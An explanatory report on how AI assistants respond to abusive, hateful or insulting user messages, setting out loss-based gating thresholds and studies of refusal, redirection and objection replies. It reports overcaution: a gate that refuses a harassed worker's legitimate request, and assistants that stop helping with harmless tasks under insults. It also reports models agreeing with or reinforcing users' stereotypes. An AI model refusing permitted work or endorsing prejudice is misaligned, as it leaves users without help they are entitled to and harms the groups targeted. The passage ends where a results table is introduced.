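- *Stated intent.* If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse help that it would otherwise have given. A list of common slurs could thus be acceptable for someone building a chat filter but not for someone planning to harass a neighbour.
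- *Unclear intent.* The model should usually assume good intentions. It should never ask about the user's intent just to decide whether to refuse.
- *Distress.* In conversations about mental health, the model should never change the subject or quit. This rules out the 2020 reply for some of the users who most need an answer.

The norm on unclear intent rules out responding to a borderline score by asking "Are you quoting someone?" and refusing if the answer is no. Asking would work poorly in practice because a user with bad intentions can lie, and an honest user would have to justify a harmless message.

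OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version of the document on October 29, 2026. The new version groups the norms under five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Requests for a roast should therefore still outrank the policy against abuse, if that policy kept its place in the ranking. The revision also dropped some guidance on kindness and love of humanity, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

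Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith compare rules with judgement in *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026. Rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder for users to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement and reserve firm rules mainly for cases where mistakes have very serious consequences.

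They also argue that training a model on a narrow rule can change its wider behaviour. Their example is a model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when that doesn't help. Such a model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule to object to every slur could plausibly have a similar effect, since the assistant would have to reproach the worker in (c).

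The constitution allows Claude to set boundaries openly when a user insults it or keeps abusing it, but doesn't set a fixed response to each level of hostility. *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot* (Prada, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a separate rule for users, which bans abuse of Claude only when it is "sustained" and "needless". A single message's harm score can't establish either condition, because judging whether abuse is sustained takes more than one message (rules that count repeated offences are covered later), and judging whether it is needless takes some idea of why the user is doing it.

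An assistant might not always follow its developer's written norms. OpenAI states that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. An operator that depends on these norms should test the assistant on its own example messages.

### A rule with three replies

An operator can use the single-threshold rule to choose between acting on a message and answering it normally. The same method works for a gate with three replies if the operator estimates a loss for each reply in each situation. Suppose the losses are as follows.

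| Reply | Loss if the message is harmless | Loss if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Continue (answer normally) | 0 | 10 |
| Object to the language or the claim | 1 | 4 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

Objecting to a harmless message is a nuisance, while refusing it leaves the user without help. If the message is harmful, an objection prevents part of the harm and a refusal prevents all of it. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the message is harmful. The expected losses are:

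- continue: 10p
- object: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 4 = 1 + 3p
- refuse: (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 4p

Continuing is better than objecting when 10p is less than 1 + 3p, which means p is below 1/7, or about 0.14. Objecting is better than refusing when 1 + 3p is less than 4 − 4p, which means p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The gate should therefore continue when p is below 0.14, object when p is between 0.14 and 0.43, and refuse when p is higher. The table checks one value in each range.

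| Probability of harm | Continue | Object | Refuse | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 3.80 | Continue |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 2.80 | Object |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 2.80 | 1.60 | Refuse |

The option to object helps most when the operator is unsure. With only two replies, the gate would switch from continuing to refusing at 4/14, or about 0.29, where each has an expected loss of 2.86. Objecting at that point has an expected loss of 1.86, about a third less.

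If the loss from objecting to a harmless message rose from 1 to more than 2.4, with everything else the same, objecting would not be the best reply at any probability. The loss may already be that high for an operator whose assistant objects in a long, preachy paragraph. The losses here are only illustrative. Tests of which reply works, covered in the next section, are a better basis for setting them.

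The middle range is also useless if few scores fall in it, as with the reasoning guard model whose scores were nearly all zero or one.

### The six messages under the rule

Suppose a detector reads each message alone and gives the probabilities below. The numbers are invented, but they follow the errors described in earlier sections, with high scores for slurs and swearing and low scores for polite bigotry.

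| Message | Probability of harm | Reply under the rule | More suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Insult to the assistant | 0.85 | Refuse | Correct the mistake, perhaps object |
| (b) National group "stupid" | 0.80 | Refuse | Object |
| (c) Slur in a request for help | 0.55 | Refuse | Support the user |
| (d) Demeaning jokes | 0.30 | Object | Refuse |
| (e) Call for violence | 0.97 | Refuse | Refuse to go along with it and try to calm the user |
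| (f) Reclaimed word | 0.35 | Object | Recommend films |

Only (e) gets roughly the right reply. Moving the two boundaries would not fix the rule, because to refuse (d), the gate would have to refuse everything scored 0.30 or higher, including the film question and the worker's request. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily help either. Even with perfect calibration, 45 of every 100 messages scored 0.55 would be harmless, and the worker's could be one of them.

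The rule uses one probability and one set of losses for messages that need different ones. The harmful message in (a) insults the assistant and the one in (b) attacks a nationality, so a refusal has a different effect in each case. The meaning of the score depends on the message's category and target, so the gate needs both as inputs along with the score.

### Adding the category and the target

In (a) the assistant is the target, and the user still needs the right date. A refusal therefore has a loss of 4 whether the insult is real or the detector is mistaken. Suppose the operator has a rule about how users treat the assistant, and sets the loss at 2 for ignoring a real insult and 1 for objecting to one. Continuing then has an expected loss of 2p and objecting has a loss of 1 at any probability, so the gate should select an objection when p is above 0.5. At 0.85, the assistant would object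 and correct the date in the same reply. An operator without such a rule could set the loss for ignoring an insult at zero, and the assistant would then continue at every score.

Message (b) contains no request, so the operator can remove refusal from the possible replies. The system then either continues or objects, with the boundary at a score of 0.14. A score of 0.80 is above that boundary, so the system objects.

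For (d), the detector has to estimate a different probability, that the user wants text that demeans a group, however polite the request is. If a detector trained on requests puts this probability at 0.95, the original losses give expected losses of 9.5 for continuing, 3.85 for objecting and 0.2 for refusing. The gate therefore selects refusal, using the same boundaries that failed before.

In (c) and (f), the gate's decision should depend on whose hostility the slur expresses. The worker in (c) is repeating a supervisor's attack, and the user in (f) isn't attacking anyone. A detector that accounted for this might lower both probabilities to 0.03, and the gate would continue. That is enough for (f), where the user would get a list of films.

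If the assistant continues, it could still give the worker a poor reply, such as a cold summary of complaint procedures. A low harm score means the message isn't an attack, but the user may still have been the victim of one, so the gate needs a fourth reply, support, which depends only on the category and target. The assistant would acknowledge what happened, explain how to record and report the remark, and offer to help write the complaint. It wouldn't ask the worker to leave out the slur, because the exact words may be important evidence.

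A gate that uses all this information could check each message in the following order.

1. If the user is asking for hateful or abusive text about others, refuse, and offer a harmless alternative where there is one.
2. If the user is calling for violence or threatening it, refuse to go along with it and respond to the danger.
3. If the user is reporting abuse or asking for help with it, give support.
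4. If the user is attacking a group without asking for anything, object.
5. If the user is attacking the assistant, carry on with the task and object if the operator's rules call for it.
6. Otherwise, answer normally.

The order of the steps matters when a message meets the conditions of more than one step. A message that insults the assistant and asks for bigoted jokes meets the conditions of steps 1 and 5, and should get a refusal. Step 1 also comes before support because someone could present a request for bigoted jokes as a complaint about a colleague who tells them. Step 2 has to consider only the user's own intentions. Otherwise, a person who reports a neighbour's threat to attack local families would get the reply meant for the neighbour.

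Each step still uses a score, which is the probability that the description fits. But every extra label adds a chance of error. If a system identifies the category, the target and any quotation correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right for only about 86% of messages. A gate that used just one score would be simpler to test and to explain to users, which would help an operator with few staff, but it would still refuse the worker in (c), however carefully the staff tested it.

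When the labels are uncertain, the assistant can often choose wording that suits more than one interpretation of the message. If the system can't tell whether the user in (b) believes that people from a certain country are stupid or is repeating what a relative said at dinner, the assistant can explain why the claim is false without accusing the user of prejudice. The same explanation challenges a user who believes the claim and gives one who was quoting it an argument to use against the relative.

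## Refusal, redirection and firmer replies

To choose sensible losses for a gate, an operator needs to know how people react to each reply. Most tests of these reactions date from 2018 to 2024. They used voice assistants, social chatbots and robots, and the offensive messages were mainly sexual or sexist, so the results apply only partly to today's general-purpose assistants.

### Eight kinds of reply

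The table shows eight ways to answer message (a), where a user swears at the assistant for getting a date wrong.

| Reply | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | Declines to respond to the remark | "I'd rather not respond to that." |
| Silence | Gives no reply | (nothing) |
| Redirection | Moves to another subject or back to the task | "The treaty dates from 1648. Do you need the other dates too?" |
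| Empathy | Acknowledges the user's feelings | "That must be frustrating, and I'm sorry about the mistake." |
| Boundary setting | Explicitly objects to how the user is speaking | "Please don't call me that. Let me check the date." |
| Rebuke | Tells the user off | "You should be ashamed of talking like that." |
| Retaliation | Insults the user back | "You're the idiot here." |
| Playing along | Accepts the remark or joins in | "Guilty as charged! I'm hopeless." |

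An assistant can combine several of these, for example by setting a boundary and then returning to the task.

Boundary setting, rebuke and retaliation are all firm replies, but only boundary setting addresses the user's language without judging the user. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it defines losing composure under hostility. A model stays composed if it calmly sets a boundary, but not if it mocks the user, tells them off or collapses into distress, for instance by calling itself a failure, apologising over and over or abandoning the task. An empathetic reply can therefore fail by this definition if it keeps apologising.

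Researchers use these names inconsistently. Some call "I'd rather not talk about that" avoidance, and others would call it a polite refusal, so a study's example replies are a better guide than its labels.

### Three standards of success

Studies judge replies by at least three standards.

- **Observers find the reply appropriate.** Researchers show people an exchange and ask them to rate the assistant's part in it.
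- **The user stops.** Researchers count how many users send another offensive message after the reply.
- **The user stays satisfied.** Researchers ask users for a rating or measure how long they go on talking.

A reply can do well by one standard and badly by another. Playing along with a bigoted joke might delight the user but appall everyone else. Ending the conversation at the first insult would stop the abuse, but it would also stop the assistant from helping the user. Onlookers' opinions matter most in a group chat or a game, while the operator of a private homework helper would probably care more about the other two standards.

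### What onlookers prefer

*A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) was the main early test of how appropriate people find different replies to abuse.

1. They searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abuse, most of it sexual, and condensed what they found into 109 typical messages.
2. In July and August 2018 they sent these messages to 12 ordinary systems, including Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, and to five adult chatbots that served as bad examples. They collected 2,441 replies.
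3. Two experts sorted the replies by type.
4. A group of 472 crowd workers rated the replies. "Appropriate" meant acceptable behaviour in a work environment.

Each worker scored replies against a reference reply, and the researchers converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1. The differences between scores therefore mean more than the scores themselves. The table gives the average scores for the main types of reply.

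| Reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Rebuke | 0.423 |
| Deliberate change of subject | 0.414 |
| Playing along | 0.408 |
| Evasive answer | 0.401 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Retaliation | 0.341 |

Polite refusal was clearly rated highest, and flirting and retaliation lowest, but the differences were modest compared with the variation among individual ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a polite refusal is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a rebuke only about 59% of the time, and higher than one of retaliation about 69% of the time.

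People liked polite refusals best, but the systems of 2018 rarely gave them. Cortana politely refused 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. The highest-rated system, a language-learning chatbot called Alley, did so 31% of the time.

The ranking also changed with the kind of abuse. The next table gives the average rating, with the rank among all types of reply in brackets.

| Reply | Questions about gender or sex | Sexual comments | Sexual insults | Sexual demands |
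|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.478 (1) | 0.493 (1) | 0.491 (1) | 0.465 (2) |
| No answer | 0.422 (4) | 0.470 (2) | 0.465 (2) | 0.420 (7) |
| Rebuke | 0.404 (8) | 0.407 (7) | 0.453 (3) | 0.434 (3) |
| Evasive answer | 0.376 (10) | 0.414 (5) | 0.417 (7) | 0.483 (1) |
| Joke | 0.440 (2) | 0.396 (8) | None given | 0.432 (4) |

Rebuke ranked eighth after a question such as "Are you gay?" and third after a sexual insult or demand. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant should match its firmness to the kind of abuse. It supports only a limited version of that idea, because rebuke never ranked above polite refusal, and the top reply to sexual demands (similar to "I'm still figuring that out") was evasive rather than firm.

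The comparison isn't entirely fair to rebukes either. Raters judged only the replies the 2018 systems produced, so the rebukes that followed insults may have been better worded than those that followed questions. A careful designer would not write the paper's example of a rebuke, in which the assistant complains that the user should show more interest in its feelings.

Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average score of 0.308, their lowest for any type of reply. Those aged 18 to 24 rated evasive answers lower than other age groups did. Differences between men and women were small.

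The study has two larger limits. First, as Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge, the raters were onlookers, so their ratings can't show whether an abusive user would stop. Second, all the messages concerned sex or gender, and none resembled (a), where a user is angry about a mistake, or (b), where a user insults a nationality.

### Firm replies written for the purpose

Onlookers may like firm replies more when they are well written. In *How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?* (De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2024), 11 women and 11 men chose between common replies from commercial assistants and new ones that the researchers had written using studies of harassment between people. The evaluators preferred the new replies in every case except the question "What is your gender?", which they may not have considered harassment.

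Women and men preferred different replies when the message was more aggressive. After "Can you take off your clothes?", women tended to choose a reply that called the behaviour unacceptable and identified it as sexual harassment, while men tended to choose "I'm digital." The same people then listened to the most popular replies in a neutral, an assertive and an angry voice. For every reply, at least 73% of both women and men preferred the assertive voice, which was serious and direct without sounding angry.

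With 11 people in each group, one person's choice changes a percentage by nine points, so the differences between women and men are only suggestive. But the preference for an assertive tone is too consistent to dismiss. De Grazia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on harassment between people with a similar result, in which participants judged assertive replies more effective than ignoring a comment or reacting aggressively. Neither result shows what makes a harasser stop, because both are about what people approve of.

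### Tests with real Alexa users

The best evidence on whether users stop being offensive comes from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots for the public. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) tested several replies with Stanford's chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) was a larger follow-up covering 13,276 offensive conversations between May and August 2020. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory, these users had chosen to be offensive.

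When a list of offensive phrases matched what a user said, the chatbot gave a scripted reply. The researchers then measured the re-offence rate, the share of these conversations in which the user said something else offensive. They compared the following replies:

- *Polite refusal*: "I'd rather not talk about that."
- *Empathy*: "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't", followed by an apology for letting the user down.
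- *Objection*: "That is a very suggestive thing to say", followed by a suggestion to move on.
- *Asking why*: "Why did you say that?"

They also tested adding a change of subject ("So, who's your favorite musician?") and adding the user's first name. The chatbot asked users for their names at the start, so it could use a name only with those who gave one.

| Reply | Re-offence, first test | Re-offence, follow-up |
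|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Polite refusal, name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Polite refusal, new subject | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Polite refusal, name, new subject | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Empathy, new subject | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Objection, new subject | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, name | 63.8% | 94.7% |

A polite refusal that used the user's name and changed the subject had the lowest re-offence rate in both tests. Among the replies that changed the subject, empathy came next, ahead of objection. In the follow-up, the refusal's lead over empathy is small enough to be chance. A calculation from the sample sizes shows that the paper's margins of error are only one standard error wide. With the usual 95% margins, the rates are 40.6% plus or minus 3.3 points for the refusal and 43.2% plus or minus 2.3 points for empathy. The refusal's 6.5-point lead over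 objection is less likely to be chance.

The two tests gave different results about which part of the best reply makes it work. In the first, the name accounted for most of the benefit, and changing the subject alone didn't help. In the follow-up, changing the subject roughly halved the re-offence rate, and the name helped only when combined with it. Li and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The follow-up result deserves more weight because it comes from more than 800 conversations for each reply, but an operator should check it on its own product.

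A plausible explanation for the follow-up's result is that a question gives the user something else to answer. After a bare refusal, the user has to choose the next subject and may return to the one they just raised. Users who re-offended typically did so in their next turn after a bare refusal, but about seven turns later if the chatbot had changed the subject. Users who didn't re-offend mostly left at once after a bare refusal, but stayed for about 13 more turns after a change of subject. Users given a new subject therefore had far more opportunities to offend again, but did so less often.

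An objection or an expression of sympathy keeps the conversation on the offence a little longer, which may be why both did slightly worse than combining the user's name with a new subject. Li and colleagues expected hearing their name to make users feel less anonymous and more engaged. Users who heard their name may also have been friendlier to begin with, since the system could only use names that people had volunteered. But 93.8% of these users re-offended after a refusal that used their name without changing the subject, so they can't have been much friendlier than the rest.

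Asking users why they had made an offensive remark was the worst reply in the follow-up, perhaps because a user who explains such a remark is likely to repeat it. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that adding the user's name to the question made this worse in their test by prompting users to defend themselves.

In Cercas Curry and Rieser's study, onlookers rated polite refusal highest, but nine out of ten users in the follow-up re-offended after a polite refusal alone. An operator that relied only on onlookers' ratings could therefore choose a reply that barely reduces abuse.

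When an assistant has a task to finish, redirection should usually lead back to that task. In (a), giving the corrected date changes the subject to something the user asked for. Paranjape and colleagues' chatbot also handled complaints separately from abuse. If a remark was more critical than offensive, such as "you are not very smart", the chatbot acknowledged the user's frustration before moving on.

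Neither test measured satisfaction separately for each reply. Li and colleagues could not try jokes or sterner methods because the competition's rules required them to keep customers happy. Conversation length is a rough substitute, and by that measure objecting did little harm. Users who stopped offending stayed for 12.3 more turns when the chatbot objected and changed the subject, and 13.5 when it politely refused and changed the subject. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes another test in which a chatbot changed the subject after every unsafe message and human evaluators still found it engaging.

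### Empathy, guilt and anger

In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) studied emotions that might make people stop abusing voice assistants. They assigned 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at three assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants rated their guilt, anger and shame. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two.

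Guilt could plausibly lead people to stop, but the experiment measured feelings, not later behaviour. The participants were also insulting a machine because a researcher asked them to, so they may have felt guilty for different reasons from someone who does it for fun. Cercas Curry and Rieser made this criticism of an earlier study by Chin and Yi. The live Alexa follow-up suggests that any effect on behaviour is modest. Replies that expressed empathy and changed the subject reduced re-offending by only 3.4 points compared with replies that politely refused and changed the subject.

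The wording of the empathetic replies is another problem. Winkle, Jackson and colleagues point out in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* that nearly all of them were apologies, in which the assistant said it felt terrible and was very sorry for its mistakes. An apology suits (a), where the assistant did make a mistake. After a sexual demand or a racist remark, the assistant has nothing to apologise for, and an apology in a female voice could reinforce the stereotype that women should put up with abuse. Zeng and colleagues found that models that apologise more receive less hostility overall, but most of the variation in hostility between models came from the users they attracted.

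### Prejudice against people outside the chat

The replies so far were mainly for responding to abuse of the assistant or sexual talk. In (b), "People from [country] are stupid", the user attacks people who aren't there to answer. If the assistant replies by asking about the user's favourite musician, the user could reasonably take this as agreement, or at least as a sign that the remark was acceptable.

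Early chatbots often replied inappropriately to offensive messages, a problem that *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* calls the "yea-sayer effect". In *Just Say No* (2021), researchers gave language models 500 offensive threads to continue, and a classifier labelled about 30% of the replies from DialoGPT (an early chatbot model) and 41% of those from GPT-3 as offensive. The human replies on Reddit were also highly offensive and often agreed with the thread, which suggests that models could have learned the habit from such replies.

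Newer models still sometimes reinforce a prejudice, usually in subtler ways. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B, in conversations on 240 stereotypes. A language model played the user and adapted its questions to the replies. The same model, called separately, labelled a reply biased if it endorsed, justified or normalised the stereotype. Every model gave some biased replies. In ten-turn conversations, some of these first appeared after the fifth turn, so an operator that tests only the first reply would miss them.

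This is indirect evidence about (b), because the simulated users were told not to state negative stereotypes openly. A reply that ignored a stereotype and changed the subject would probably also have counted as unbiased, so the study can't show whether people take such a reply as agreement.

Experiments with robots come closer. For Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 watched a video of a robot with a female voice and face encouraging girls to study robotics. A young man insulted the robot, and in the version for older pupils he also swore at it and said that "girls should be in the kitchen". The robot then gave one of three replies, which in the older pupils' version were:

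- *Refusal*: "I won't respond to that", which was one of Siri's standard replies to abuse at the time.
- *Argument*: "That's not true, gender balanced teams make better robots."
- *Retaliation*: "No! You are an idiot. I wouldn't want to work with you anyway!"

Girls found the robot more credible when it argued or retaliated than when it refused to respond. Boys found it about equally credible in all three versions, and the argument may have reduced their bias about girls and computer science. A later study by Winkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 225 adults in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Participants again found the robot more credible when it stood up to the abuse, whatever their country, gender or earlier bias.

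These results favour answering over flatly refusing when a remark insults a group, at least when other people are watching. Of the two firm replies, argument is the better choice because it raised credibility as much as retaliation did, without using an insult. The experiments didn't test a polite change of subject, and because the speaker was an actor, they don't show how a real speaker would react. His remark also attacked both the robot and women, so participants may have approved of the robot defending itself as much as they approved of it defending girls.

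Who delivers the objection can matter too. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a study in which people's impressions of a robot that challenged gender stereotypes depended on the robot's apparent gender, the genders of the observer and the person it was talking to, and whether the stereotype was about men or women. A text assistant without a name or voice may avoid part of this problem.

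### Whether to object to a prejudiced remark

The main argument for objecting is that silence can make prejudice seem normal. Although changing the subject did well in their own test, Li and colleagues warned that if an assistant never points out that a remark is offensive, users may come to expect such remarks to go unnoticed among people as well. UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) raises the same concern about evasive replies such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question". Its figures, such as 95,000 sexually harassing messages to a Brazilian bank's chatbot in one year, show that harassment of chatbots is common, but not that it spreads to people. Winkle and colleagues cite somewhat better evidence, an experiment in which a robot's response to immoral requests affected how people applied moral norms afterwards.

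Objecting also seems to provoke little extra abuse. In the Alexa follow-up, the re-offence rate was 47.1% when the chatbot objected before changing the subject and 46.6% when it politely refused first instead. Given the usual margin of error, objecting could raise the rate by about four points or lower it by about three. An operator that wants its assistant to object on principle can therefore do so without expecting much more abuse, provided the assistant then changes the subject. However, most of the offences in that test were sexual, and people may defend a belief about a nationality more stubbornly than a crude joke.

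One argument against objecting is that detectors make mistakes, and a person who was only quoting a relative's prejudice will resent being accused of bigotry. Such a mistake does more damage when the objection is firmer.

Critics can also argue that an objection may provoke the user and is unlikely to persuade them. In Searchable's data, 8% of hostile messages followed a safety refusal or a lecture. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot in a cathedral that ended its conversation with visitors who kept going off topic. One of them then called it "a whore". None of the experiments above shows a prejudiced speaker changing their mind. A private chat has no audience to reassure, so an objection that doesn't persuade the speaker may achieve nothing.

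Someone also has to decide what counts as prejudice. Most people would call (b) prejudice, but remarks about immigration or religion range from plain bigotry to ordinary political opinion. An assistant that reproached users for ordinary political opinions would be taking sides, and with millions of users it would do so on a large scale.

These objections apply strongly to rebukes but fairly weakly to a short factual disagreement. The assistant can dispute the claim in (b) without judging the person who made it by replying, "That isn't true of any country, and people vary far more within a country than between them," so the reply also suits someone who was only quoting. For a contested political opinion, the assistant can supply facts and leave the judgement to the user.

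Users seem to tolerate disagreement on harmless subjects. Paranjape and colleagues had their chatbot share opinions on subjects such as cats and then asked users whether they wanted to continue. About 59% did when the chatbot always agreed with them, and the same share did when it first asked for their reasons and then disagreed. Only 53% did when it disagreed immediately and then let the user persuade it. People are less attached to their views on cats than to their prejudices, but the result suggests that an assistant should ask for the user's reasons before it disagrees and then keep to its position.

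The reply can then be firmer for more serious remarks. Winkle and colleagues cite American research in which people preferred robots to respond in proportion to the offence. For a stereotype, one sentence of disagreement is probably enough. For (e), the call to attack families, the assistant should say plainly that it won't support violence. In a group chat, members of the insulted group may be reading, so the case for an explicit objection is stronger at every level of seriousness.

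Tests with current assistants have so far focused on the assistants' own behaviour. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured whether assistants set boundaries, stepped back or kept working under repeated abuse, but not how users reacted. An operator that wants to know which reply works on its own users could repeat the Alexa experiment, randomly choosing between a brief disagreement and a change of subject after remarks like (b). It would need to record complaints from harmless users as well as further offensive messages, because the re-offence rate alone would not measure the harm done by false alarms.

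## Repeated abuse and ending the conversation

An insult that deserves a one-line objection the first time may deserve a firmer reply the tenth time, but a gate that scores each message alone gives both the same score. If every insult scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, a user can send a hundred of them and all will pass.

### Adding up scores

To detect persistence, a system has to carry information from one message to the next. Three simple methods do this.

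- A running total adds up all the scores so far.
- A decaying total shrinks the old total by a fixed fraction before adding each new score, so older messages gradually count for less. In the example below, it shrinks by half each time.
- A strike count is the number of messages that score above a set level, here 0.6.

Suppose a user wants help with a spreadsheet. The system acts when the running total reaches 1.5, the decaying total reaches 1.0 or the strike count reaches 3. Bold type shows where each method first acts.

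| Message | Score | Running total | Decaying total | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "That formula's wrong, you useless thing." | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2. "Wrong again. You're pathetic." | 0.75 | 1.45 | **1.10** | 2 |
| 3. "Fine. What does this error mean?" | 0.10 | **1.55** | 0.65 | 2 |
| 4. "Thanks, that fixed it." | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 5. "Now the chart's broken, you idiot." | 0.70 | 2.30 | 0.89 | **3** |

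The running total crosses its threshold on a civil question, just as the user is calming down. Because the total can never fall, any long enough conversation will eventually cross the threshold. Thirty harmless messages that score 0.05 each also add up to 1.5. If the scores are calibrated, the total estimates how many hostile messages the user has sent (about two here). That estimate is useful in a report on the conversation, but it is a poor trigger for ending the conversation.

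The decaying total triggers action on message 2, when the user is angriest, and then drops. If every message has the same score *s* and the system keeps a fraction *d* of the old total, the total approaches s / (1 − d). With *d* at 0.5, a long run of harmless messages scoring 0.05 never gets past 0.10, while a run of insults scoring 0.7 approaches 1.4. The weakness is that a user can keep the total down by spacing insults out. If they send one insult scoring 0.7 after every two messages that score zero, the total never gets past 0.8. Keeping a larger fraction of the old total would catch this user, but the total would also fall more slowly after a user stops being abusive.

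Strikes are the easiest method to explain to users, who can understand "this is your second warning". But a user who stays just below 0.6 never gets a strike, and false alarms accumulate in long conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages has an 88% chance of getting at least three strikes. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the chance is 1.4%. Real mistakes are not independent, so some users will get more false strikes than these figures suggest. For example, the worker in (c) might repeat the supervisor's slur in every draft of the complaint and get a strike each time.

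None of these methods accounts for why the user is hostile. The spreadsheet user was angry about wrong formulas, and a correct answer ended the first outburst. An operator could use a decaying total to decide when the assistant should object, and have a language model read the whole conversation before the system does anything more drastic.

### Apologies and rising hostility

Hostility tends to grow during a conversation. In the chatbot conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, word patterns for insults, threats and other abusive language matched 0.84% of users' first messages and 1.25% of their twelfth. Among conversations that reached at least twelve user messages, the rate rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, so the rise isn't explained by unusually hostile users talking for longer. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common at the start, which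 suggests that users plan those in advance, while insults more often come from frustration during the conversation. Many of the matches are false alarms, so the true rates of abuse are lower.

Users were also more hostile after an apology. At least one word pattern from the study's eight categories matched 3.16% of messages directly after an apology, compared with 1.66% of messages after other replies.

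Assistants apologise mostly when something has gone wrong, which also makes users angry, so a link between apologies and abuse doesn't show that apologies provoke it. The invented figures below show how this shared cause could produce nearly the same gap even if apologies had no effect. In this example, the assistant struggles with 1,000 hard requests and does well on 9,000 easy ones.

| Requests | Apologies | Hostile messages after them | Other replies | Hostile messages after them |
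|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| Easy | 450 | 6 (1.4%) | 8,550 | 120 (1.4%) |
| All | 950 | 31 (3.3%) | 9,050 | 145 (1.6%) |

Among hard requests, users are equally hostile whether or not the assistant apologises, and the same is true among easy requests. The gap in hostility appears only in the totals, because the assistant apologises more often when the request is hard.

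Zeng and colleagues' own analysis supports part of this explanation. After they controlled for refusals, the length of the last reply and similar factors, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology. The figure fell to 1.25 when they also controlled for whether the user had been hostile one message earlier. The odds of hostility were about 27 times as high for users who had just been hostile, so many apologies probably came during an outburst that would have continued anyway. The researchers don't claim that apologies cause hostility. The remaining difference could be a real effect of apologies, or it could come from something they couldn't measure, such as how bad the assistant's last answer was.

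Hostility was also more likely after a refusal, with odds 1.97 times as high. Users who don't get what they asked for may be more likely to lash out, whatever words the assistant uses. In a small sample of genuine apologies, 57% only deflected the user's complaint. Zeng and colleagues recommend improving the answer instead of apologising again. To find out whether the apology itself does harm, an operator would have to add or remove it at random.

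The relation reverses when models are compared with each other. Among 24 models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (correlation −0.47). Both findings can be true because an assistant apologises more in conversations that are going badly, while assistants that apologise often tend to be carefully trained ones that give users less reason for anger.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that such assistants also attract calmer users. But a model's apology rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with hostility in users' first messages, which were written before the model had replied. Better answers therefore seem the more likely explanation. With only 24 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.74 to −0.08.

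### Eight assistants under escalating insults

Some assistants stop helping a user who keeps insulting them, even if the task is harmless. Guey and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on eight models, which they accessed through an API without adding their own instructions. Each model went through 56 conversations of five user messages, for a total of 448 conversations and 2,240 replies.

In 48 of each model's conversations, the user began with a neutral request about coding, facts, planning or writing, then became frustrated, insulted the assistant, abused it personally and kept up the abuse. The researchers wrote eight scripts for these conversations, each in English and Chinese, and ran each version three times. In the other eight conversations, the user stayed frustrated but never made personal insults.

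Three language models judged every reply, and the majority decided each label. The labels cover five measures.

| Measure | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disengagement | The assistant says it won't continue and offers no way to resume | "I will leave the conversation here." |
| Soft withdrawal | The assistant steps back in some other way | "Let's stop for now and pick this up later." |
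| Availability | The assistant explicitly offers further help | "I can help when you are ready." |
| Task work | The reply contains code, edits, facts, plans or explanations | A corrected line of code |
| Boundary setting | The assistant responds explicitly to the user's tone | "I will not engage with insults." |

A hard disengagement can't also be a soft withdrawal or include an offer of further help. The measures can otherwise overlap. For example, an assistant might object to an insult, fix the code and offer more help in the same reply.

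The next table shows how many of the 48 final replies met each description.

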